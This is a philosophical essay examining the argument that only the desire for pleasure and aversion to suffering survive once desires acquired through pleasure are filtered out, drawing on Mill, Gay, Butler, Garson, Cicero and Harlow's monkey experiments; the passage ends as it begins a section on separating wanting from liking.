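# Hedonism as what remains when acquired desires are filtered out

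## What is claimed when only pleasure is said to remain?

Hedonism is a family of views that give pleasure and pain a special place among the things people want, or among the things worth wanting. It goes back to ancient Greece and flourished among nineteenth-century British utilitarians, but few philosophers defend it now. One argument for hedonism starts from how people acquire desires. A man might take a job at twenty because he wants things that wages buy, such as a room, meals and a holiday by the sea. By sixty he has more money than he will ever spend, but he still wants more, now for its own sake, and losing a sum he would never have touched would spoil his week.

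John Stuart Mill used the love of money to illustrate this kind of change in "Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible", a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and is valuable only for what it will buy. But people come to associate money with those things and want it "in and for itself", often more than they want to spend it. Mill thought that the love of virtue could develop in the same way.

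Now suppose that people acquired all their other desires in this way, and that each can be traced back to pleasure or to relief from suffering. If someone discarded every desire acquired this way, only the desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering would remain. These two are the *hedonic residue*, and a procedure that discards desires because of how they arose is an *origin filter*.

The argument depends on the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desires. A person has an *intrinsic desire* for something if she wants it for its own sake, and would still want it if she didn't believe it led to something else she wants. She has an *instrumental desire* for it if she wants it only because she believes it leads to something else she wants. Many desires are mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the case of a father who wants his child to do well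 partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. His desire counts as intrinsic because he would still have it if a good sleeping pill let him sleep regardless. Some philosophers write "basic" or "ultimate" instead of "intrinsic", but the differences do not matter here.

An *acquired desire* is one that a person gained through learning or experience, and it need not be instrumental. A man may care for its own sake whether the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, win, but he was not born caring. Such a desire has an *instrumental origin* if its object was first a means and only later an end, as with the man and his money. It has an *associative origin* if its object repeatedly accompanied pleasure or relief and the pairing alone produced the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A small child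 wants a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence tends to come before both. The child may notice that she is useful and want her there for that reason. On Schroeder's theory, even a child that never makes the connection will tend to come to want its mother's presence for its own sake.

These claims differ from *psychological hedonism*, the view that the only things anyone wants for their own sake are his own pleasure and freedom from pain. Heathwood's encyclopedia article *Hedonism* lists what look like clear counterexamples: people want their children to be happy, their team to win, or a piano part to come out right, and some want things that will happen only after their deaths. An argument from origins is compatible with all of these. The man at sixty does want money for itself, and the argument concerns only how he came to want it that way.

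Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, makes a related distinction between what a desire is for and what sustains it. He calls the traditional view, that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain, *inferential hedonism*. According to *reinforcement hedonism*, ultimate desires can have any object, including another person's welfare, but they persist only because they are associated with pleasure. A thesis about how desires originate is different from both, since a desire might begin because of pleasure and persist without it, or begin in some other way and persist only because it brings pleasure.

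*Value hedonism*, finally, concerns what is good, not what people want. It is the view that only pleasure is good in itself, and only suffering bad in itself, for a person. The words "for a person" matter because, as Silverstein (2000) points out in *In Defense of Happiness*, pleasure at someone else's misfortune may make life better for the one who enjoys it and still be morally reprehensible.

### The argument in steps

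With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Every desire other than the desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering arose from those two.
2. A person should discard any desire that arose in that way.
3. The desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering pass the same test.
4. So, once a person has discarded what she should, those two alone remain.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who dislikes it has to quarrel with a premise. All three ask for more than a quick reading suggests.

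Premise 1 has to cover every desire, not just most of them. If nearly all desires grew out of pleasure but curiosity, say, did not, then curiosity would pass the filter too, and pleasure would not be the only thing left. The closest published argument is in Silverstein's paper. Building on the work of the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he holds that all of people's desires, including those for friendship and autonomy, owe their existence to experiences of happiness. But he calls Brandt's claim that conditioning by pleasure is the *only* fundamental way of acquiring desires the most controversial part of the theory, and he adds that his own case would still stand if happiness were merely a large part of the story. Unlike the filter argument, his does not discard any desires. He uses their history to argue that they are weak evidence against hedonism, and for that purpose it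 may be enough that happiness is a large part of the story.

Doubts about premise 1 are also old. In *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), Henry Sidgwick considered the doctrine that people's original impulses were all directed towards pleasure or away from pain, and that association produced the rest. He could find no evidence that even tended to prove it.

Premise 2 is a recommendation, and psychology alone could not establish it. A man might accept that he came to love his friends through a series of pleasant dinners and see no reason in that to love them less. As for premise 3, if the test is whether a desire grew out of a desire for pleasure, the desire for pleasure passes almost automatically. It is less clear that it passes a test someone might have had an independent reason to apply.

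### From what remains to what is good

Anyone who gets as far as 4 will feel the pull of one more step:

5. So only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only suffering is bad in itself for a person.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because step 4 is about which desires remain after a procedure and step 5 is about value. Heathwood finds the same gap in the older argument from psychological hedonism to value hedonism, which he credits to Epicurus, Bentham and Mill. Even if people wanted only pleasure for its own sake, it would not follow that nothing else is good for them. That conclusion also requires the premise, which users of the argument often leave unstated, that nothing can be good in itself for someone unless he wants it for itself.

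The argument from origins cannot simply borrow that premise, because the man at sixty desires money for its own sake, and so the premise does not rule out money as good in itself for him. The argument needs a narrower premise, that only the object of a desire that *passes the filter* is good in itself for a person (with a matching clause for aversions and what is bad). This is harder to motivate, because if a person's actual desires settle what is good for her, it is odd to ignore most of them, and if they do not, it is odd to consult the two that remain. On an intermediate view, her desires settle her good once their faults are corrected, but then growing out of pleasure must be a fault in a desire, comparable to resting on a mistake. So the step to 5 depends on whatever defence there is of premise 2.

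Heathwood's second objection also applies here. With a premise of this kind, pleasure is good for a person *because* she wants it. That is a desire theory of welfare, a rival to hedonism, so the argument reaches the hedonist's list of goods through that rival theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* similarly observes that the argument from motivation makes hedonism a consequence of a form of subjectivism about value. Brandt seems to have accepted this, since Silverstein reports him as thinking that happiness is the only thing good for a person and that it is good only because people desire it. Mill's version may have had other support. *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* (Feldblyum 2024) argues that it rested on further commitments about the foundations of ethics, including an empiricist theory of knowledge.

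Silverstein argues that if all desires lead back to happiness, this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good in itself for a person. This is an inference to the best explanation, and a more mundane explanation is available. Perhaps pleasure is what trains human desires, in which case it would train them in the same way whether or not knowledge and friendship were also good.

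### Three filters and one list of wants

"Filtering out" desires can mean at least three things, and the argument is easier to believe when they run together.

The *means filter* removes whatever a person now wants only as a means. The *former-means filter*, the simplest kind of origin filter, removes whatever she first wanted as a means, even if she now wants it for itself. The *information filter* removes whatever she would stop wanting if she knew the relevant facts and had them vividly in mind. Loeb (1995) describes two well-known versions of the information filter. Railton identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. Brandt counts a desire as rational only if it would survive the fullest criticism by facts and logic. A related but more ambitious test uses *extrapolated volition*, which is what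 a person or humanity would want after knowing more, thinking longer and developing in ways they would endorse.

Suppose a woman named Clara wants five things: money, knowledge, the welfare of her friend Tom, sweet food, and relief from back pain. Suppose also that her history is as follows.

A woman began saving to buy a house. She now likes having the money for its own sake, but she would lose this desire if she clearly pictured what another thirty years of hoarding would be like. She learned chemistry to please her teachers and now just wants to know how things work, and no fact would change that. She came to care about Tom over many pleasant evenings with him, but she never thought of looking after him for the sake of the evenings, and she would go on caring however much she learned. As a baby she reached for sweet things with no further aim. Now she eats cake purely for the pleasure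 of the taste, and she would stop wanting it if she took a long look at her dental X-rays. (Garson notes that an ultimate desire can become an instrumental one, as this one did.) She wants her back to stop hurting for its own sake, as she always has.

| What Clara wants | Means filter | Former-means filter | Information filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | stays | goes | goes |
| Knowledge | stays | goes | stays |
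| Tom's welfare | stays | stays | stays |
| Sweet food | goes | stays | goes |
| Relief from pain | stays | stays | stays |

The means filter removes only Clara's desire for cake, and she loses nothing she would miss. The desire will soon return as long as she wants pleasure and believes that cake brings it. Hardly anyone objects to this filter, and if psychological hedonism were true, it would be enough to leave the hedonic residue, with no need to look into anybody's past. An argument from origins is therefore interesting only to people who think that psychological hedonism is false.

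The former-means filter is harsher because it removes money and knowledge, both of which Clara now wants for themselves. It also keeps sweet food, which is awkward because that is the only item on her list that she wants solely for the sake of pleasure. A defender can apply both filters in turn, but Tom's case would still be a problem.

The information filter does not depend on how a desire was acquired. Clara's desires for money and knowledge have the same kind of history, but the filter removes only her desire for money, because the facts would put her off money and not knowledge. Brandt believed that this filter would favour pleasure in the long run, but whether it would depends on whether acquired desires survive when people learn the truth about them. On the stipulated facts it does not favour pleasure, and Clara's desire for Tom's welfare passes every filter in the table. If she had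 first cultivated Tom for his cooking, the former-means filter would remove that desire too.

### Wanting to turn on taps

Tom's pleasant evenings are the kind of origin that the argument is about, so his survival may seem unfair. But they are an associative origin, not an instrumental one, and an example from another debate shows how much this difference matters.

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, starts with a woman who wants a drink of water. Normally, her desire for the drink is basic, and her desire to turn on the tap depends on that desire and on her belief that turning the tap is a good way to get a drink. He then imagines a second woman, who has associated turning taps with the pleasure of a cool drink and has thereby acquired a basic desire to turn on taps. If both women learn that the water has been cut off, the first loses interest in the tap, while the second still wants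 to turn it on.

Pleasure caused this desire, but the desire is not for pleasure. Hubin observes that whether a desire is basic depends on how it now relates to the person's other desires and beliefs, not on what caused it. So it is a mistake to infer that because she learned to want this through pleasure, she *really* wants pleasure. That inference would reintroduce psychological hedonism without argument.

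She could have this desire without ever having turned a tap in order to drink. Suppose that in her childhood somebody else always turned it, and she watched the handle turn and then got her water. The pairing is the same, but she never pursued turning the tap as a means. Her desire therefore passes both the means filter and the former-means filter, and so does Clara's concern for Tom.

To leave only pleasure and relief, then, the argument needs a wider origin filter, one that also removes desires with an associative origin. This makes premise 2 harder to defend. There is some reason to drop a desire whose object used to be a means. The man at sixty wanted money for a room and a holiday, and he has had both, so his desire no longer serves its purpose. But the woman's fondness for taps never had a purpose, so if she ought to give it up, that can only be because pleasure produced it. Hubin would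 not accept that as a reason. On his view, any basic desire a person has, even a desire to turn on a tap, gives her some reason to act on it.

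## How could desires for other things grow out of pleasure?

People first want money as a means to other things, and some later come to love it for its own sake. Premise 1 requires every desire outside the hedonic residue to have developed in a similar way. In 1731 a clergyman named John Gay (not the author of *The Beggar's Opera*) described how this might happen, in a dissertation that Edmund Law put at the front of his English translation of William King's *An Essay on the Origin of Evil*.

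### Gay's resting places

Gay was replying to Francis Hutcheson, who had pointed out that people approve of virtue and care about others without first working out what they stand to gain. Hutcheson concluded that they must have a moral sense and a benevolent affection that work like instincts. Gay accepted the observation, and agreed that people admire a good character even when it works against their interests. But he thought these feelings needed further explanation. If a strong and immediate feeling were enough to prove an instinct, he argued, we could also add a "pecuniary sense" to explain misers. Some people's taste for money is as strong as other people's taste for virtue, yet they were not born with it.

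In his own account, Gay assumed that pleasure is the only thing people pursue for its own sake. They call a thing good if they expect it to produce pleasure, and imagining it gives them some pleasure now, which leads them to desire it. But people can think about only a few things at once, so Gay argued that they take shortcuts in practical life, just as someone checking a proof stops at a proposition he already trusts instead of tracing every line back to the axioms. They settle on certain means to happiness as "resting places" and treat them as ends, and after a while they forget why they chose them.

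A man first notices the advantages of money. He therefore takes pleasure in having it, wants it, works for it and enjoys getting it. Eventually he stops thinking about the steps between money and happiness and connects the two directly. The connection persists long after his money has stopped benefiting him. Gay thought the same was true of knowledge, fame, reading, building and planting. His remarks on esteem suggest how this would work for fame. A person's happiness depends on how others treat him, and their treatment of him depends on what they think of him, so in gaining their esteem he in effect gains happiness. Someone who has learned this may end up wanting the admiration of people he will never meet.

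These desires began as desires for a means to something else, but Gay explains envy more by association. When two people compete for the same thing, one's success is the other's loss, so the loser comes to connect his rival's success with his own pain. Years after the competition has ended, he still winces when he hears that the other man is doing well, even in an unrelated business.

Gay added that people often learn these associations, perhaps most of them, from others rather than forming them themselves. A son, for example, tends to pick up his father's vices and political party. This is plausible, but it raises a problem for premise 1. If the son adopted the party to win his father's approval, pleasure still played a part in how he came to care about it. If he simply absorbed what the people around him loved and hated, his attachment may trace back to his great-grandfather's pleasure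 rather than his own.

Showing that a desire could have arisen from pleasure does not show that it did. Gay complained, fairly, that Hutcheson had argued for instincts by ruling out the alternatives and might have missed one. But Gay's own case rests largely on extending to virtue what is obviously true of money. David Hartley, in *Observations on Man* (sixth edition, 1834), described Gay's thesis rather exactly when he wrote that Gay had asserted "the possibility of deducing all our intellectual pleasures and pains from association". Hartley recalled in his preface that hearing of this thesis set him thinking about the power of association, which led to the book. *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* reports that Gay's dissertation also influenced David Hume, James Mill and John Stuart Mill.

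### Mill's parts of happiness

Mill used much the same example as Gay, the lover of money, and put power and fame in the same class. He added that things desired in this way can become part of a person's happiness. Virtue, he wrote, is not originally part of the end that people pursue, but it can become part of it, and has done so for those who love virtue disinterestedly. On his view, a person who wants virtue for itself wants it as part of his happiness, and this desire is no more distinct from the desire for happiness than the love of music is. Mill thought of happiness as a concrete whole whose parts can include music, health and virtue.

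He said this because he wanted to prove that people desire nothing except happiness. If money and virtue are parts of happiness, then people who love them for their own sake are not the counterexamples they appear to be.

G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Mill confuses means with end when he calls money "part" of the happiness of a man who wants it for itself. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money in a bank is neither a pleasure nor part of one. It may cause pleasure, but then it is a means. If the man wants the money itself, he wants something other than pleasure. Mill did say that merely possessing money makes such a person happy, so he could reply that the part is the man's enjoyment of having it. But then the enjoyment is the end and the money is a means again, so Mill would have to give up the claim that the man wants money for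 itself. Mill could also mean something broader by happiness, such as a life full of things one loves. That would avoid the objection, but "people desire only happiness" would no longer be a hedonist claim.

The argument from origins works better without Mill's claim that things like music and virtue can be parts of happiness. If they were, discarding the desires for them would discard part of the happiness that is supposed to remain. The argument needs the love of money to be a separate desire that grew out of the desire for pleasure. Mill also didn't regard this kind of growth as a fault to correct. He thought life would be poor, with too few sources of happiness, if people could not come to love things that had at first left them indifferent.

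### Learning without reasoning

Gay's miser first works out that money is useful and later forgets this. The modern versions by Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, which Silverstein sets out, don't require that reasoning. Brandt held that people come to desire experiences or states of affairs they associate with pleasure. He called it "just a fact of human nature" that people learn to want, for their own sake, things that reliably lead to other things they want. Railton described the process as reinforcement. A person's desires grow stronger when acting on them brings happiness and weaker when it brings unhappiness. Over time he tends to be left with the desires that have brought him happiness, and many of these will be intrinsic desires for things other than happiness.

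This mechanism is the strongest support for premise 1 because it can produce desires with either kind of origin. It works whether or not a child notices that its mother is useful. It also explains how a desire can persist without the pleasure that produced it. Silverstein imagines someone who takes up philosophy because he enjoys it. The enjoyment strengthens his desire to study until he wants to do it for its own sake, and he would continue even if it stopped making him happy.

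The account can also explain why adults seldom look like hedonists. Sidgwick observed that people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure tend to miss it, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Silverstein, who uses the account to defend hedonism against the experience machine, combines this paradox with conditioning. Chasing happiness directly tends to end in disappointment, so the habit weakens. Friendship and autonomy tend to bring lasting happiness, so the desires for them grow, eventually becoming stronger than the desire for happiness itself. If that is right, people's strong desires for other things are no evidence against premise 1, because a lifetime of learning from pleasure would produce them.

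But Sidgwick's examples raise a difficulty. He thought that only people with a keen curiosity that takes their minds off themselves could fully enjoy study. If a person has to be curious before he can enjoy studying, the enjoyment cannot be what first made him curious. A defender might say that the interest began as something else, as Clara's interest in chemistry began with wanting to please her teachers, and that the pleasure of studying later strengthened it. That may be true of Clara, but it does not follow that everyone's curiosity began this way.

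Railton's version also doesn't explain where a person's first desires come from. It starts with someone who already has some desires, and happiness then strengthens some and weakens others. He says only that happiness can explain the resulting desires "in part". Premise 1 requires something closer to Brandt's stronger claim that people have no other fundamental way of acquiring desires.

### Would the love of money last?

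Psychologists often model this kind of learning with a simple rule. Suppose that a light comes on before an animal gets food, and let V be the value that the animal attaches to the light. After each trial, V moves part of the way towards the reward that the animal received:

new V = V + 0.3 × (reward − V)

The reward is 1 if the food arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The 0.3 is a learning rate, chosen for illustration. V starts at 0, and the table shows three trials with food followed by three without.

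| Trial | Reward | Reward minus old V | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.490 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.657 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.460 | 0.322 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.322 | 0.225 |

The gains shrink as V approaches the reward, because there is less left to learn. When the food stops, V falls by 30 per cent on each trial, and after ten trials it would be below 0.02. It would fall faster if something unpleasant happened instead. With a reward of −1, V would drop from 0.657 to 0.160 after one trial and below zero after two. This fits Silverstein's claim that his philosophy student would eventually give up if he had enough unpleasant experiences.

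In the case of money, the cue is the money itself, the reward is the pleasure of what it buys, and V is treated as the strength of the desire. (This favors the theory, because V is more naturally an expectation of reward than a desire.) By sixty the man has stopped buying things that please him, so the simple model on its own predicts that his love of money will be fading, and that old misers will be rare. But Mill describes a desire to possess money that "goes on increasing" while the desires for the things it would buy fall away.

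Perhaps the man's desire persists because he never tests it. V changes only when there is an outcome to learn from, and someone who never spends anything never finds out that spending no longer pleases him. But this would not make the desire grow.

Or perhaps money still brings him a reward now and then, when it covers a hospital bill or saves him from a fright. If it does so on every fifth trial, V settles into a cycle between about 0.09 and 0.36, averaging 0.20, so the desire survives in a weaker form. A man used to being rewarded one time in five would also reasonably take longer to notice that the rewards had stopped than a man used to being rewarded every time. The rule leaves out this possible effect because V is a single number and doesn't record how regular the rewards were.

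He may go over his accounts every Sunday just out of habit. But a habit of checking accounts is not a desire for money, and it doesn't explain why losing a sum he would never have spent ruins his week.

The most promising explanation is that he enjoys thinking about his money. Gay wrote of the "phantastical" pleasure of having money, which doesn't require spending it. If each thought of his fortune gives a reward of 0.4, V falls from 0.657 to 0.580, 0.526 and 0.488, and then levels off at 0.4 instead of going to zero. If the reward is greater than 0.657, his love of money will grow, as Mill said it does.

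The thought probably pleases him, even though there is no longer anything he wants to buy, because he wants the money. In that case the desire produces the pleasure, which in turn sustains the desire. This loop could continue for decades, but it could not have started the desire, because the pleasure depends on the desire already being there.

### Garson's reinforcement hedonism

Garson's reinforcement hedonism holds that ultimate desires last only through their association with pleasure. On the rival view, inferential hedonism, someone who wants a friend to recover has made a kind of inference from the friend's recovery to his own enjoyment. Reinforcement hedonism doesn't require this inference. It gives a central role to the pleasure of imagining a desire's satisfaction, which can be enough to sustain the desire. So a monk can want sex all his life and never have it, because he enjoys the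 thought of it. Someone can also enjoy imagining revenge while knowing he would probably not enjoy taking it, which is hard to explain if he wants revenge only for the pleasure it will bring.

Garson rejects inferential hedonism mainly because of an argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson about how parents came to care for their children. Natural selection could have produced parents who want their children to do well for the children's sake, or parents who want only their own pleasure and happen to enjoy looking after children. Both designs use beliefs and desires, so one was probably as available to evolution as the other. Neither should use more energy, since it takes no more effort to think "you eat ice cream" than "I eat ice cream". But the second design also depends on the belief that childcare will be pleasant, and a parent who loses that belief may stop looking after the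 child. The direct desire is therefore more reliable and more likely to have evolved.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the hedonistic parent's belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could shift it, making the two parents equally dependable. Garson answers that the belief still has to develop, so one more thing can go wrong, and even a small difference in reliability can matter over evolutionary time. This seems right, but it shows only which design was more likely, and Garson treats the argument as strong but defeasible evidence.

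Reinforcement hedonism is compatible with both sides of an old dispute. Joseph Butler argued in the 1720s that people want external things themselves, and that getting those things is pleasant only if people already want them. Jeremy Bentham wrote that pain and pleasure govern mankind. Both can be right if pleasure controls which desires last but is seldom the thing desired.

The other part is empirical and comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. On his theory, behaviour depends on two systems. One contains goals and beliefs about how to reach them. The other contains reflexes, conditioned associations and habits, which generally serve the body's needs. The first system can adopt goals that are bad for the body, and pleasure and pain serve to correct them. In one experiment, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous some hours later. The rat kept seeking sugar water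 until it tasted it again and immediately felt sick, after which it quickly lost interest. Until then, it was pursuing something it would no longer enjoy, much as a miser who never spends keeps pursuing money.

The experiment is good evidence that feelings adjust desires. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement hedonism, since an inferential hedonist could say that the rat learned that sugar water was unpleasant and so stopped wanting it. Garson accepts this and relies on the evolutionary argument to rule out the inferential reading. The experiment also doesn't show that *only* pleasure and pain keep ultimate desires in place. Garson says this is probably the strongest objection to his view, and admits that he has no argument ruling out another mechanism.

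He also says that it would count against his view if a single brain process both caused pleasure and strengthened desires, without the pleasure contributing to the strengthening. Some researchers think that dopamine signals work roughly like this. Pleasure would then accompany the growth of a desire without producing it, much as thunder accompanies lightning damage. In 2016, Garson did not think the evidence was decisive, and research on how wanting and liking can occur separately bears directly on the question. Such a discovery would be at least as bad for premise 1, because a person's desires could match his past pleasures perfectly without having arisen from pleasure.

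One could protect either view by defining "pleasure" as whatever strengthens desires, but then both would be uninformative. Garson recognizes this problem and points out that a desire *could* grow stronger even if pleasure played no part, so his theory might turn out to be false. He has no precise definition of pleasure, but he expects one to come from neuroscience.

Even if the theory is true, Premise 1 does not follow, because the theory is about what maintains desires and not about where they come from. Garson compares a person's ultimate desires to a population under something like natural selection. Pleasure preserves some of them, others die out, and he allows that some of the original population may be innate. A baby might be born wanting sweet things and keep the desire because sweet things are pleasant. Pleasure would then explain why the person still has the desire at forty, but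 the desire would not have grown out of a desire for pleasure, so an origin filter would not remove it.

The evolutionary argument further weakens premise 1. If Sober and Wilson are right, natural selection probably gave parents a desire for their children's welfare that does not derive from a desire for their own pleasure. Pleasure may well help to sustain that desire. But anyone who uses their argument to move from inferential to reinforcement hedonism has accepted a likely counterexample to the claim that every other desire began with pleasure.

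## Are there desires that pleasure did not teach?

If natural selection gave parents a direct concern for their children, then premise 1 has at least one exception. One way to look for others is to study creatures that have had little time to learn. A newborn has had hardly any pleasure from which to acquire desires, so its wants should be roughly the ones that an origin filter would leave in an adult. Philosophers argued from infants in this way more than two thousand years ago.

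### What newborns want

In Cicero's *De Finibus*, a set of dialogues from the first century BC, a speaker named Torquatus presents the Epicurean version. He claims that every animal seeks and enjoys pleasure from birth, and avoids pain as far as it can, as long as nothing has corrupted it. He infers that pleasure is the highest good. Epicurus thought this needed no more proof than that fire is hot or honey is sweet, but Torquatus offers some arguments for anyone who disagrees.

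Torquatus looks at infants because they have not yet picked up what Epicureans regarded as the errors of adult life. Epicurus divided desires into those that are natural and necessary, those that are natural but unnecessary, and those that are neither. A newborn presumably has none of the third kind. So Torquatus applies something like an origin filter, except that he examines people before they acquire the suspect desires instead of removing the desires afterwards. He objects to these desires because he thinks they rest on mistakes about what is good, whereas the objection in the argument from origins is that they grew out of pleasure.

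Babies clearly like milk and hate being hurt, but premise 1 also requires that they start out wanting nothing else, which is much harder to observe.

Cicero's Stoic speaker, Cato, argues against Torquatus that desire comes before pleasure. He thinks a living creature is attached to itself from birth and wants whatever keeps it in its natural condition. His evidence is that infants want what is good for their health, and reject the opposite, before they have ever felt pleasure or pain. If an infant also enjoys getting what it needs, the enjoyment is a by-product. Cato adds that everyone would rather have sound limbs than deformed ones that worked equally well, and that children enjoy working things out for themselves even when they gain nothing by it.

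Cato's main claim is hard to check by watching babies. A baby that turns to the breast in its first hour has not yet tasted milk, but it may well have felt hungry, and hunger is unpleasant. Cato also admits that he is partly motivated by a fear that immoral conclusions would follow if nature had put pleasure among the earliest objects of desire. That gives him a reason to hope the Epicureans are wrong, but it isn't evidence against them. As for the children, they do enjoy working things out, and the Epicureans could say that this is why they do it.

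Cicero, speaking for himself, rejects the evidence of animals altogether. An animal's instincts may be wrong even though nobody has corrupted them, just as a stick may grow crooked without anybody bending it. He then sides with the Stoics about infants. He thinks it an open question whether pleasure is among the first things they want. But premise 1 depends on the claim that they want nothing else at first, and it seems to him the height of ignorance to suppose this and leave out their limbs, their senses, the activity of their minds and their health.

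Cicero had another objection, which Ward (2024) examines in detail in *The Appeal to Nature in Cicero's De finibus*. For Epicurus, the highest pleasure was the settled state of being free from pain, such as no longer being thirsty. But infants seem to seek livelier pleasures, such as the pleasure of drinking. If so, they don't want what Epicurus recommended. Ward takes Cicero to be asking for a plausible connection between what a newborn wants and what an adult should aim at. Observing newborns cannot establish that connection on its own, because it doesn't show how creatures develop.

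The argument from origins is less exposed to this objection. The hedonic residue includes both the desire for pleasure and the aversion to suffering, so it doesn't matter much which of them moves the infant. Premise 1 is also itself an account of development, tracing adult desires back to those two. But that account needs its own evidence, and the Stoics had a rival account in which mature values also grow out of early impulses, but not out of an impulse towards pleasure. Cato compares wisdom to a friend whom a man meets through somebody else and later values more than the person who introduced them.

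The observations that seem least connected to food and comfort concern activity. In the fifth book of *De Finibus*, a speaker remarks that infants cannot keep still and that slightly older children delight even in games that are hard work. Cicero also mentions animals that enjoy running and roaming, and birds that show signs of affection and memory, and he thinks that some of this has nothing to do with pleasure. His own descriptions weaken this claim, since the animals enjoy running and the children delight in their games. Still, the observations suggest that young creatures don't play only because play has brought them food or comfort. Perhaps a child enjoys being active because it already wanted to be active.

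### Hunger before the meal

Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) that people enjoy eating food and do not enjoy swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The appetite comes first and is directed at the food, and the pleasure comes from satisfying it.

Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument in two steps. Some pleasures arise only because they satisfy an earlier desire for the thing enjoyed. So people sometimes want things other than pleasure for their own sake. Tilley added the word "some", since a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who wasn't wanting one.

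Butler tried to refute the view that people ultimately want only pleasure, but Sober (1992) argued that he failed. Hedonism is a claim about why people want things, and Butler's premises only cover what they want. Suppose a woman orders mussels because she expects to enjoy them. Her enjoyment will come after her desire, as Butler says, but her expectation of enjoyment came before the desire and may be the whole reason for it. A hedonist can therefore accept everything Butler says about appetite.

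The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in the eighteenth century. He reasoned that if a man will enjoy doing a good deed only because he wants to do it, he cannot expect to enjoy it until he wants to do it, so the expectation cannot explain the desire. Tilley rejects this version too, and there is an easy counterexample. A man who has just finished breakfast can expect to enjoy his dinner because he knows he will be hungry by then.

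Butler's argument works better against premise 1 than against psychological hedonism. Sober's reply works because someone can expect a pleasure before having it, but learning from a pleasure requires actually having it. If a baby could enjoy its first milk only because it already had an appetite for milk, it did not acquire that appetite by enjoying milk. A baby at its first meal probably doesn't expect to enjoy the taste either, since it has never tasted anything like it.

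The argument's weak point is its assumption that the first pleasure needed an appetite. Sweetness may please a newborn whether or not the child already wanted anything, as a breeze can please an adult. The desire for milk could then have grown from that pleasure. The same goes for warmth and softness. Curiosity is harder to explain this way if Sidgwick was right that only people who are already curious fully enjoy study.

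Tilley thinks the argument is still valuable because it blocks a common inference from the fact that people enjoy getting what they want to the conclusion that they want only pleasure for its own sake. If someone enjoys getting a thing *because* she wanted it, her enjoyment is no reason to think that what she really wanted was the enjoyment.

Butler also thought that happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, such as those for food, honour or a neighbour's good, so someone who wanted only his own happiness would have none. This is too strong if breezes and sunsets can please people without any prior desire. But a person who discarded every desire except the desire for pleasure would still lose many of the ways people get it.

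### Milk, cloth and wire

Some twentieth-century psychologists held a theory much like Schroeder's, that love for a mother is a "derived drive" which infants learn because she relieves their hunger and thirst. A real mother provides milk, warmth and something to hold on to, so her baby's behaviour cannot show which of these made it love her. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, tested the theory by building artificial mothers that could provide these things separately. He discussed this work in *The Nature of Love* (1958), his presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

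The idea came by accident from the way Harlow's laboratory housed its infant monkeys. Staff took them from their mothers a few hours after birth, raised them on bottles, and kept a folded gauze diaper on the floor of each cage. Harlow reported that the monkeys became deeply attached to the diapers and showed distress when staff briefly took the diapers away once a day. Cloth seems to have mattered to them almost from the start, since Harlow's address includes a picture of a one-day-old monkey responding to a cloth pad.

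He then gave infants two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and wood and one covered in soft cloth. Some infants got their milk from the wire mother and others from the cloth one. Over 165 days, both groups clearly preferred the cloth mother, as Harlow and Zimmerman (1959) described in *Affectional responses in the infant monkey*. If infants learned attachment from feeding, those fed by the wire mother should have grown fonder of her over time, but they did not. According to Psychology Notes HQ's *Harlow's Monkey Experiment*, a teaching page, the monkeys spent about 17 or 18 hours a day on the cloth mother and about one hour on the wire one.

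The experimenters also frightened the infants with strange objects, including a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum. Harlow (1959) reported in *Love in Infant Monkeys* that the great majority ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them, and that this preference grew stronger with time and experience.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* describes how infant monkeys raised without real mothers became reclusive and went on clinging to their diapers. A normal infant might not care so much about cloth, but the clinging itself was probably not a product of the strange upbringing, because Harlow found that monkeys with real mothers also cling to them for many hours a day and run to them when frightened.

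The experiments are strong evidence against the feeding theory, but their bearing on premise 1 is less clear. Harlow attributed the infants' attachment to bodily contact and "the immediate comfort it supplies", and comfort is presumably a pleasure. The infants may have come to love the cloth mother through long hours of comfortable clinging. Their attachment would then still have been learned by association, but with the comfort of touch instead of milk. This would also help to explain why, as Harlow observed, attachment to a mother lasts for life. Under the simple learning rule applied earlier to the miser's love of money, an attachment produced by milk alone would fade after weaning, whereas comfort can go on rewarding the infant long after that.

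The day-old monkey is harder for a defender of premise 1 to explain, because it had little time to learn. Perhaps softness pleased it at the first touch, and it then came to want the cloth. Or perhaps it was born wanting to cling, and felt comfort because it was doing what it wanted. We can't tell which from Harlow's experiments, because the monkeys both wanted the cloth and found it comforting. A better test would use something that an animal wants but has never enjoyed.

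### How researchers separate wanting from liking

To run such a test, researchers have to measure desire and pleasure separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the motivational pull of a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure taken in it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a 2011 essay on the website LessWrong, summarises how he and others measure the two.

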